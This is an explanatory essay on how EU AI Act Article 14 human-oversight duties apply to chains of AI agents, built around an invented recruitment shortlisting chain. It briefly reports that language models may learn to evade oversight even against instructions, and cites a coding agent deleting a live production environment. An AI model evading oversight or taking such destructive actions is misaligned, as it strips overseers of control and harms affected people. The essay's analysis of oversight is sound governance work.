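# Human oversight of AI agent chains whose intermediate outputs no person reviews

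## Chains of AI agents and the law that requires their oversight

Human oversight of an AI system means a person understands the system well enough to monitor it and can stop or overrule it when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, requires this oversight for AI systems in uses where errors can seriously harm people, such as hiring. The requirement is easiest to picture when one system shows one result to one person. Companies now also build systems from several AI agents that pass work to each other, and the person at the end may see only the final result. Neither the Act nor its planned standards have settled whether that person is overseeing the system, or how a company could prove it.

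Nannini, Smith and colleagues list five features that distinguish an agent in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). An agent breaks a goal into ordered sub-tasks and calls outside tools such as databases, browsers or email. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes things outside itself (by sending a message or altering a record, for example), and adjusts its plan based on the results. They consider tool use the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

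The AI Act does not define an agent. It regulates the "AI system", defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent meets every element of this definition, so the Act covers agents without having to name them. Amendments of July 2026 added "Agentic AI" to a list of technology codes for outside assessment bodies, but did not define it.

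In a delegation chain, one agent assigns part of a task to another and uses the result. A person instructs the first agent, the orchestrator, which divides the task and assigns the parts to sub-agents. These may call tools or further agents of their own. A handoff occurs each time one agent passes an instruction or a result to another. Most of what the agents produce is intermediate output, which one agent makes for another in whatever format the next step needs and which is not intended for a person to read. The final output is the document, decision or action that leaves the chain.

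Companies divide the work this way for ordinary reasons. A narrow step is easier to test and replace than one large program. Steps can run side by side, a cheap model can do the simple ones, and access to a sensitive database can be limited to the agent that needs it. The largest saving is in staff time, but only if nobody has to approve each step. Nannini and colleagues point out that if every approval holds up the whole chain, the organisation has an incentive to cut back on approvals.

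### An invented recruitment chain

In an invented case, an employer has one vacancy and 400 applications, and uses a chain of agents to draw up a shortlist of ten. A recruiter types in the instruction and attaches the job description. The orchestrator then hands the work on four times.

| Handoff | What the sub-agent does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extracts facts (qualifications, employers, dates) from each application | 400 records |
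| 2 | Checks the facts for consistency and against outside sources such as professional registers | 400 checked records |
| 3 | Scores each checked record against the job description | 400 scores |
| 4 | Ranks the applicants and summarises the ten highest | Ten summaries for the recruiter |

The first three steps produce 1,200 intermediate outputs. At two minutes each, a person would need 40 hours to read them, and the employer bought the chain to save that time. So the recruiter, who is also the overseer (the person assigned to oversee the system), reads ten summaries. The recruiter can reject any of the ten or run the chain again, but knows nothing about the other 390 applicants. If the extraction agent misread a date and pushed a strong candidate down to sixtieth place, the recruiter could not tell from the ten summaries.

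### Why the chain is high-risk

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they can do. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels, from highest to lowest risk: practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring; high-risk uses, which it permits under strict conditions; systems of limited risk; and the many remaining systems, which have minimal or no risk. The Commission lists CV-sorting software as an example of high risk.

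An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment and, as quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, includes systems used "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

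A shortlisting tool can still be high-risk when a recruiter makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a collection of worked examples, describes a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who are free to review and override its suggestions. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. It also classes a background-check system as high-risk because the system's output heavily influences who advances in practice, even though human review is formally part of the process.

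The extraction and checking agents in the invented chain would probably be exempt on their own, because they do roughly the same work as two systems the Commission exempts. One only organises the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The other checks a professional accreditation against an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". But in the chain, the agents' results feed a score that determines whose name reaches the recruiter, so a company could hardly rely on the exemption for the chain as a whole.

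### Who has to show what

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. Under the definitions reproduced by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. If a single software company built all the agents in the recruitment chain and sold the chain under its own brand, that company would be the provider and the employer would be the deployer. An employer that built the same chain for itself would be both.

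Classification can be harder when a customer uses a general-purpose agent platform to screen applicants, which its provider never designed it to do. Nannini and colleagues noted in April 2026 that it was still an open question whether point 4(a) covers the platform in that case, and that the Commission had missed its February deadline for guidelines on classification.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets the Act's requirements, which include risk management, data quality, logging, accuracy and, in Article 14, human oversight. Most Annex III uses require no outside inspector at this stage. Under paragraph 2 of the article on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, systems in points 2 to 8 of the annex, including recruitment, go through "internal control" without a notified body (an independent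 assessor that a national authority has designated). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out a short procedure in which the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and checks its design and development process. The company that built the recruitment chain therefore initially decides whether ten summaries give a recruiter effective oversight, though an authority may disagree once the chain is in use.

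Providers of biometric systems, which fall under point 1 of Annex III, may choose internal control only after applying harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. If neither exists, a notified body must make the assessment. A provider of a recruitment system still assesses its own system when there is no standard, but with less guidance. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses if internal control proves too weak.

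### What a standard would change

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to give technical detail to a legal requirement. The Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards lists ten areas, including human oversight and logging, in which it has asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, for standards under the AI Act. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts them with experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission sends observers, who do not draft. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

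That reference gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Without a cited standard, the provider must argue from the text of the Act that it complies.

Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* page. The standard on human oversight is now in draft as prEN 18229-1. If the final version describes only a reviewer in front of a single output, the seller of the recruitment chain could satisfy every clause and still have to argue, from the Act alone, that a recruiter given ten summaries also oversees the extraction, checking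 and scoring.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. According to the recitals, standards and guidance arrived late and national authorities were set up slowly, which led to costs too high to justify keeping the original date.

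The requirements apply to systems already on sale before the date of application only if their design changes significantly after that date. If even one unit was lawfully sold beforehand, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A recruitment chain first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale, unchanged, without ever having to meet the oversight requirement, unless it is intended for use by public authorities, in which case provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption may be of little use to providers of agents, who tend to revise their products often. Replacing the model behind the scoring agent, for instance, might well count as a significant design change, and the full requirements would then apply.

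### Oversight of outputs that nobody sees

Some months before these amendments, Nannini and colleagues wrote their paper as a compliance map for companies that provide agents. Section 10.2 covers human oversight in systems of several agents and builds on the paper's earlier conclusion that telling an agent to respect oversight is not enough. A language model may have learned to evade oversight from its training text, or because further training rewarded evasion, and it may then do so even where its instructions plainly forbid it. Oversight therefore needs "external constraints", limits that the software around the model enforces whatever the model generates. With a single agent, these limits fairly clearly belong between the agent and its tools. Their place is much less clear in a chain, where an orchestrator delegates to specialised sub-agents that each call tools and alter records, possibly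 over long periods, with no person approving the individual actions.

On this reading, the drafters of Article 14 had a fairly self-contained system in mind. The paper cites the American standards agency NIST, which launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and pointed to three changes: decision chains grow longer and harder to see into, coordination between agents produces new behaviour, and meaningful real-time oversight of long-running processes becomes impossible in practice. The recruitment chain, with its 1,200 unread outputs, shows the first change and could easily show the second. If the extraction agent favours certain phrases and the scoring agent rates those phrases highly, applicants gain or lose from an effect that testing either agent alone would not reveal.

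The paper's central problem is that any standard spelling out Article 14 must say what effective oversight is when several agents delegate work to one another and no person is shown their intermediate outputs individually. The Act requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use, but Nannini and colleagues find no validated method for telling whether measures remain commensurate along a whole chain. Reading ten summaries may be enough to catch a badly written one but almost useless for catching a skewed score. ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document on human oversight that went to ballot in November 2025, does not fill this gap because it does not specifically address compound systems of agents.

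The "must" is an inference. The draft on human oversight was confidential when the paper appeared, and the paper says that it reasons from the Act's requirements to what any standard would have to contain. A committee could keep its standard general and leave chains to each provider's own risk assessment. Providers would still have to answer the question, but several hundred companies might do so separately, and authorities would have to judge their answers one at a time.

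Section 10.2 then sets out the technical, normative and standardisation research that Nannini and colleagues consider necessary. The technical work concerns intervention points, the places in a workflow where a person can step in effectively. Nannini and colleagues want formal or semi-formal specifications of what makes such a point meaningful, and architectures that structurally guarantee these points. In the recruitment chain, a natural place would be between scoring and ranking, when 400 scores exist and no applicant has yet been eliminated. Software that merely lets the recruiter open the scores at that stage provides only a nominal intervention point. The design guarantees the point if the ranking agent cannot start until the recruiter releases the scores, although a recruiter faced with 400 of them may still release them unread.

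The normative question is whether Article 14 already allows oversight that is asynchronous, audit-based or supervisory, or whether it needs amending. Rewriting it for agent chains would require Parliament and Council to pass another regulation. The paper suggests using delegated acts under Article 97, by which the Commission can change or supplement certain parts of the Act without a new law, but Article 14 is not among the provisions that carry this power, even after the European Union added more in July 2026. One of the new powers lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply, but only for AI in regulated products where product law protects people at least as well, so it does not cover recruitment. Elsewhere, the paper correctly says that secondary legislation cannot amend the essential requirements. The Commission can issue guidelines on how to apply Article 14 on its own, but as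 of early 2026 its AI Office had published none that dealt specifically with agents.

At the standardisation level, the problem is a lack of evidence. A standard needs measures of how well people perform oversight tasks, validated in settings where several agents are at work, and Nannini and colleagues say no such evidence has been published. A clause could require that the recruiter be able to detect wrongly excluded applicants, but there would be no agreed test of that ability and no figure for how many a competent overseer should find. They also doubt that measures developed for single outputs will work for chains of agents. They cite an experiment by Riedl in which changes to the prompts turned groups of language-model agents from loose aggregates into collectives with measurable synergy, and they infer that the collective is what should be assessed. The experiment is thin support for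 applying this to a recruitment chain, whose agents work in a fixed order and do not coordinate freely. However, the experiment isn't needed to support the more modest point that testing each agent separately will miss errors that arise between them.

A provider has to settle the legal level before the other two. If Article 14 requires a person to see each intermediate output, a new chain built like the invented one cannot lawfully go on sale after 2 December 2027, even if its designers place the intervention points well and test the recruiter carefully.

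## Whether Article 14 requires a person to see each step

Article 14 does not mention agents, steps or intermediate outputs. Whether it requires someone to look at each handoff depends on a few phrases in its five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces in full.

### The five paragraphs

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". A natural person is a human being, so an agent that checks the scoring agent's work may help the recruiter but cannot be the overseer. The design must make oversight possible for as long as the system is in service, but the paragraph does not require oversight at any particular moment in a run.

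Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, so oversight is partly a backstop. In the recruitment chain, good data and testing should remove most discriminatory scoring, and the recruiter should be able to catch some of what is left.

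Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where that is technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a lock that keeps the ranking agent from starting until a person releases the scores, or instruct the employer to reread twenty rejected applications for each vacancy.

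Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do. Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | The recruiter who receives ten summaries |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and address anomalies | Has no sign that the extraction agent misread a date |
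| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Can be trained to expect it, but has little to check the summaries against |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Can read the summaries, but not how the scores behind them arose |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can reject any of the ten, but cannot bring back a rejected applicant |
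| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Can do so only if a stop command also reaches the sub-agents |

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

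### What the employer owes

Article 14 binds the provider, while Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current wording in its marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system on the basis of those instructions. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the relevant authority. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Otherwise, it is free to organise its own resources for carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

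Article 26 does not plainly oblige the deployer to oversee the system. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) regard this as a serious weakness. On their reading, the provider must design for oversight and specify the measures, but the deployer has no clear duty to implement complex measures. They read the deployer's monitoring duty as requiring only passive observation and suspending use when a risk appears. They find this odd because the deployer is closest to what the system does.

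The lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), notes the same gap and calls it an essential defect, but he does not accept that employers may therefore leave a high-risk system unsupervised. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, and the deployer must follow them, so the measures bind the deployer indirectly. Wojdyło also points to Article 27, which requires some deployers (not usually private employers) to describe how they implement oversight when they assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. This requirement would make little sense if oversight were optional.

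Wojdyło's reading is more convincing, because under the alternative employers would have to appoint a competent person who never has to do anything. But Wojdyło's reading ties the employer's duty to the provider's instructions. If the instructions for the recruitment chain tell the recruiter to read ten summaries, an employer whose recruiter reads them has largely met that duty. Whether ten summaries are enough is then mainly a question about the provider's design, which Article 14 governs.

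### The strict argument

The case for requiring a person to see every step can be put in four premises:

1. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to interpret the system's outputs and to disregard, override or reverse them.
2. Intermediate outputs shape the decision.
3. Nobody sees the intermediate outputs.
4. A person cannot interpret or override an output without seeing it.

If Article 14 requires a person to see each step, the recruitment chain fails it, and so does any similar chain unless somebody looks at each intermediate output. Nannini and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they describe the oversight problem, but they leave open whether the article already permits other kinds of oversight.

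The premise that intermediate outputs shape the decision clearly holds for the invented chain, where one misread date can push a strong candidate down to sixtieth place. Many of the 1,200 intermediate outputs don't affect the shortlist, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will affect it.

Article 14(4) concerns what overseers are "enabled" to do, so the fact that nobody sees the intermediate outputs does not by itself show a breach. If the software keeps every record and score, and the recruiter can open and correct any of them, the recruiter has the ability even if most stay unopened. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the penalties that courts will enforce when human oversight has to remain effective, likewise says Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. The paper cites the Commission's draft guidelines on classification,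 under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. Those guidelines interpret Article 6(3), not Article 14, but they suggest that the Commission will look at what the person can actually change.

An archive of 1,200 records does little to satisfy Article 14(1), which requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Reading the archive would take 40 hours, and a recruiter who may open any record but has no way of knowing which one is wrong can correct an error only by chance.

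The last premise holds for correcting individual errors but not for abandoning a run. To override a particular score, the recruiter has to know about it and have some reason to doubt it. But the recruiter can disregard the whole shortlist without having seen a single score, and run the chain again or read the applications by hand.

### Which output the overseer must be able to override

The strict argument also depends on using "output" in two senses. Points (c) and (d) refer to the output of "the high-risk AI system". If the whole recruitment chain is one system, its output is arguably the shortlist, and a score passed from one agent to another is part of its internal working. (If each agent were a separate high-risk system, every handoff would carry an output in the legal sense, so a good deal depends on where one system ends.)

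The wording of paragraph 4 supports this reply. Point (a) requires that the overseer be able to monitor the system's *operation*, while points (c) and (d) require that the overseer be able to interpret and override its *output*. The drafters seem to have distinguished what happens inside a system from what comes out of it, and to have required the ability to interpret and override only for the output.

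That rules out the strict argument as a reading of points (c) and (d), but it does not make the invented chain compliant. Under point (a), the overseer must be able to detect dysfunctions such as extraction errors, and ten polished summaries do not reveal them. Point (d) is also a problem, even if only the final result counts. The chain selects ten of 400 applicants and rejects the other 390, and the rejections affect applicants at least as much as the selections do. A recruiter who can strike out a selected name but cannot restore a rejected one can override only a small part of the output.

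A provider could fix this without showing anyone all the intermediate outputs. It could give the recruiter the full ranking, with a link from each name to the original application and a control for moving people back onto the shortlist. The recruiter would only skim most of the 400 entries, so the ranking would still need a way to flag doubtful cases.

### Appropriate, proportionate and reversible

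Providers of agent chains will also rely on the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", from which Nannini and colleagues conclude that the Act does not require human intervention before every decision. The provider's risk management process determines when a person has to step in. Prior approval is unnecessary if the risk that remains without it is acceptable. A person must be able to intervene before an action that cannot be undone, or that affects fundamental rights so heavily that the remaining risk is unacceptable.

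Wojdyło, writing in In Principle, distinguishes proportionality from appropriateness. Proportionality concerns how intense the oversight is, so a low-risk system might need only periodic checks. Appropriateness concerns whether the measures suit the kind of system. He warns against using appropriateness as a reason to drop a measure. He says people must keep actual oversight, the power to halt the system, and the possibility of preventing or reversing its undesirable effects. Some systems that gain their efficiency from handling huge numbers of cases may have to become slower. On that view, the recruitment company could not defend itself by arguing that reading more would take up its customers' time.

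Wojdyło asks whether point (d) requires overseers to be able both to decide against using the system and to reverse its output, or whether one of these abilities is enough. Requiring both would in effect ban high-risk systems whose results cannot be undone, including many used in medicine and critical infrastructure, so he considers the second reading more plausible. But where nobody can reverse a result, the overseer must be able, in every case, to decide against using the system before the result takes effect.

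Wojdyło gives the example of a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and automatically removes those it suspects of cheating. Because a removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, he thinks a person must review each removal before it happens, with enough time to assess the individual case. For results that can be reversed, he would accept later review of selected cases, such as those that the people affected have challenged. He adds that good practice would include periodic tests of other results, challenged or not.

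A shortlist falls between these cases. The employer can restore a wrongly rejected applicant while the vacancy is open, but can hardly do so after someone else has accepted the job. Checking a sample of cases might therefore be enough if it happens before the interviews. Sampling the rejections would be much more useful than waiting for applicants to challenge them, because applicants who receive a standard rejection don't know that an agent misread a date.

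Even Wojdyło's strictest model does not obviously require a person to see each step. It concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether to remove a student or grant an applicant a loan. In recruitment, a person would have to consider each of the 390 rejections before it took effect. That would be a heavy burden and would remove much of the reason for buying the chain, but it is a different task from reviewing 1,200 records, checks and scores. A reviewer might well judge a rejection better from the original application than from the agents' notes.

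### The contrast with biometric identification

Paragraph 5 is perhaps the best textual evidence against the strict argument. Where the drafters wanted people to verify a result before anyone acted on it, they said so and specified how many people and what qualifications they need. They wrote nothing similar for recruitment. Even for biometric systems, two people must confirm the identification, but nobody has to inspect the intermediate calculations the software used to compare one face with thousands of others.

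The two-person check in paragraph 5 applies "in addition" to the measures under paragraph 3, so human verification is not automatic for other systems, but a provider's risk assessment may still show that a recruitment system needs it. Nannini and colleagues describe the biometric obligation as absolute, but it has an exception for police, border and asylum authorities. The Act also gives a person an active part in the decision outside paragraph 5. Wojdyło notes that Article 5(1)(d) permits certain tools for assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime only where they support a human assessment.

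Together, the replies are stronger than the strict argument. Article 14 does not require a person to see each intermediate output, but it does require that a person be able to notice when the steps go wrong and change the result for anyone it affects before the damage becomes permanent.

### Whether agents allow these abilities at all

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They argue that the abilities in paragraph 4 depend on two assumptions that often fail for agents: that an overseer can make sense of the relevant behaviour in real time, and that halting or reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible. They do not argue that somebody must read every handoff.

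On the first assumption, they point out that agents can work at a speed and scale no person can follow, particularly when several agents and sub-agents interact, and that people only partly understand how agents reason. On the second, they discuss two traditional controls. A kill-switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state to return to after an agent has done something irreversible.

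Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Pressing a stop button after the deletion would not have restored the environment. They also object that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when controlling agents depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logs.

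The last objection is slightly overstated. Paragraph 3 expressly covers measures built into the system, and the Act has a separate logging requirement. Article 14 also doesn't use the phrase "real time". The overseer must be able to monitor the system's operation while it is in service, and a recruiter who examines yesterday's scores before today's interviews is arguably doing that. The point about speed is therefore strongest for actions that take effect immediately.

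The extent of the difficulty depends on what a chain is allowed to do. The invented chain sends nothing out until the shortlist is ready, so stopping it halfway harms nobody as long as every sub-agent stops too. A recruiter can also read its records and compare an extracted date with the CV it came from. The scores are harder to check, because a language model's stated reasons for giving one applicant 61 and another 74 may not be the real ones. If the provider also let the chain send rejections and offer interview slots, the recruiter would have much less chance to reverse a mistake.

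The seller of the chain may also be unable to explain the scoring agent's limits. If the agent runs on another company's model, the seller needs detailed information from that company to help recruiters interpret results and detect failures. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's disclosure duties for model providers are not detailed enough to ensure the seller gets this information.

None of this revives the strict argument, because showing a recruiter 400 hard-to-interpret scores does not make them easier to understand. More seriously, some chains may be unable to comply however many people read the handoffs. Wojdyło argues that providers should change the architecture to meet the Act, and rejects the possible defence that an unattainable ability is not an "appropriate" one to require. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that a high-risk system cannot currently satisfy the Act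 if it is built on an agent whose behaviour drifts over time in ways the provider cannot trace.

### The overseer who takes the blame

A lenient reading of Article 14 puts the person assigned to oversight at risk. Nannini and colleagues report a warning by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who is held responsible for failures they could not realistically prevent. If the employer hires nobody from a group that the scoring agent marked down, it can point out that a trained recruiter approved the shortlist.

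The Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer, so an authority enforcing Articles 14 and 26 would pursue the companies and not the recruiter. The recruiter can still receive the blame that Fink describes, either through the employer's internal discipline or because the recruiter's name is on the decision.

Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises Fink's chapter on Article 14 and a podcast about her research on public authorities. Fink observes that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI although they lack the understanding or the time to influence them, which sets them up for failure. Her chapter organises the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. In the invented chain, the recruiter has authority over ten names, understands little of how they were selected, and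 works in a process designed to save reading time. Better training would help with comprehension but would not give the recruiter access to the other 390 applicants.

Fink's research also counts against requiring a person to approve every intermediate output. She argues that people are not good at checking whether an algorithm's outputs are accurate, and that oversight works best when it gives them tasks they can do well, such as hearing the person affected. Requiring recruiters to approve all 1,200 intermediate outputs would give them work that people do poorly and leave them formally responsible for every error they missed. Hearing an applicant's objection, with the power to reopen the file, is a much more manageable job.

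She also warns that organisations may treat the human in the loop as a reason to weaken other safeguards. That would contradict paragraph 2, which gives oversight particular importance for risks that remain after the other requirements have been met. For example, a provider that tests its scoring agent badly cannot make up for it by telling recruiters to be careful.

### Interpretation or a change in the law

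Article 14 allows later review, audits and general supervision, the kinds of oversight that Nannini and colleagues ask about. It does not specify when in a run oversight must happen, lets measures vary with risk and context, and requires prior verification only for remote biometric identification. Auditing a sample of rejections before interviews could satisfy it. An audit six months after the employer filled the post would not help the rejected applicant, although it might improve the next run.

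If Article 14 did need changing, the Commission could not change it by delegated act, because the article is not on the list of powers in Article 97(2). The current list appears in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation that also postponed the high-risk rules. Adding Article 14 to the list would raise a constitutional problem, because the EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, and human oversight is hard to describe as non-essential.

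The closest listed power is in Article 11(3), which lets the Commission update what a provider's technical documentation must contain. The Commission could perhaps use it to make providers of agent chains document how a person can detect errors at each handoff. That would force providers to produce better evidence, but it could not alter what Article 14 requires.

Clarification is more likely to come from guidelines. As amended, Article 96 provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, so one document could cover both the provider's design of a system and the employer's use of it. It could explain whether "output" includes what one agent passes to another, and when checking a sample is enough. Guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. They would still matter in practice because member states must take them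 into account in their rules on penalties.

Two changes would need new legislation: an express duty on deployers to oversee high-risk systems, which would close the gap in Article 26, and a general rule that a person must verify every rejection in recruitment, modelled on the biometric check. When the European Parliament and Council considered amendments to the Act in 2026, they changed neither Article 14 nor Article 26. This is weak evidence that they thought the articles adequate for agents, since their main aim was to simplify and postpone. Either way, the provider of a recruitment chain has to work with the present wording, and its best argument depends on giving the recruiter more than ten summaries.

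## Where one AI system ends when agents delegate across companies

Article 14 requires oversight of a high-risk AI system, so a provider must know where its system ends before designing that oversight. This is easy when one software company builds every agent in the recruitment chain. But the company might buy the checking agent from a specialist, or let the orchestrator look for one online. Each applicant's record would then leave the company after extraction and return before scoring, and the recruiter might be unable to monitor or stop what happens to it in between.

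### When several agents count as one system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, classify connected AI systems by what they do together. If several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission classifies the whole configuration as one system. This is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a high-risk system into modules that look harmless. The rule also covers agents that interact through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

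An agent can therefore lose an exemption that it would have on its own. The accreditation check, for instance, is exempt as a stand-alone tool but not when its answer feeds the scoring agent. The draft does not make this depend on one company owning all the parts.

A procedural or preparatory function stays exempt if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and does not supply outputs that materially influence the individual case. An agent that books interviews after the recruiter has approved the ten names would probably qualify, since the Commission lists interview scheduling as an exempt example. If the agent also dropped applicants who could not come within a week, it would be helping to select candidates and would be part of the high-risk system.

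The guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding, but market surveillance authorities are likely to use it as a starting point.

A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons expects the draft to stop agentic systems from being artificially split into parts. That seems right for classification, but the draft covers only that. It settles whether a combination of agents is high-risk, but not which company must design the oversight or what the others must disclose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, meaning all the companies that contribute to an AI system. *Supporting the implementation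 of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, reproduces a list that also includes guidelines on substantial modification and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale. For now, companies have to work out from the Act itself which of them is responsible for what.

### Which company is the provider

The company that sells the recruitment chain under its own name is the provider of the whole chain, even if it wrote only some of the agents. Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* summary, the original provider is then relieved of its obligations but must cooperate and hand over the necessary information.

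An employer could become a provider this way without intending to. Suppose it buys the finished chain and replaces the checking agent with one from another seller. The replacement is a substantial modification if it affects compliance and the original provider did not foresee it in its assessment. The employer then has to design oversight for a chain that it mostly did not build. A provider that wants customers to swap agents can prevent this by assessing the permitted replacements in advance.

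The draft guidelines also help clarify the status of general-purpose agent platforms, which was unclear in April. If a provider presents its platform as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission considers those uses part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising shows the platform ranking job applicants. If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment everywhere, a customer that uses the platform to screen applicants changes the platform's purpose and becomes the provider.

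The position of a company that sells only a checking agent is less certain. Read literally, the draft makes even a narrow tool high-risk once it is part of a larger high-risk system, so a customer's actions could turn the tool's seller into a high-risk provider. But the draft also classifies a tool by the purpose its own provider intends. The more sensible reading is that a seller who markets the agent for use in applicant-ranking chains takes on high-risk duties, while one who sells a stand-alone credential check is only a supplier to the chain's provider.

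### Three versions of the recruitment chain

The versions below differ only in where the checking agent comes from.

| Source of the checking agent | Who must design oversight | Who can see the handoffs | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain's provider | The provider | The provider, and the recruiter if the software displays them | The recruiter, if the provider built a stop command that reaches every sub-agent |
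| Another company, under contract | The chain's provider, with help from the seller | The chain's provider sees what goes out and comes back; the seller sees the work in between | The chain's provider can stop sending records, but needs the seller's cooperation to halt a check already under way |
| A public registry, searched at run time | The chain's provider, because it let the orchestrator choose | The chain's provider sees what goes out and comes back, perhaps without knowing who runs the agent | The chain's provider can block the next request, but cannot recall a record already sent |

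With a single provider, any remaining obstacles to oversight are design problems. The provider can record every handoff, show the recruiter the doubtful ones and make a stop command halt all the agents. But the provider probably still depends on another company's language model, so few chains have no outside suppliers.

A provider that buys the checking agent can find out less about why its results change. If the seller changes its matching rule, the agent might start returning "not confirmed" for applicants who changed their surname after qualifying. The provider would receive a well-formed answer, with no technical sign of a problem. A recruiter who opened the record would see a failed check and may well trust it. The provider could notice that failed checks had doubled, but only the seller would know that the rule had changed.

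A public registry is an online directory where companies list their agents and what each can do. An orchestrator that receives a nursing qualification from an unfamiliar country could search the registry while it processes the application, pick an agent listed as able to check the qualification, and send it the record. The provider would have tested and sold the chain before it knew which agent would do this work. If the chosen agent delegates to others, even its operator may see only part of the process.

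### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for use in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The supplier of an open-source checking agent would therefore not have to promise this assistance, but the chain's provider could run the agent on its own servers and inspect every step.

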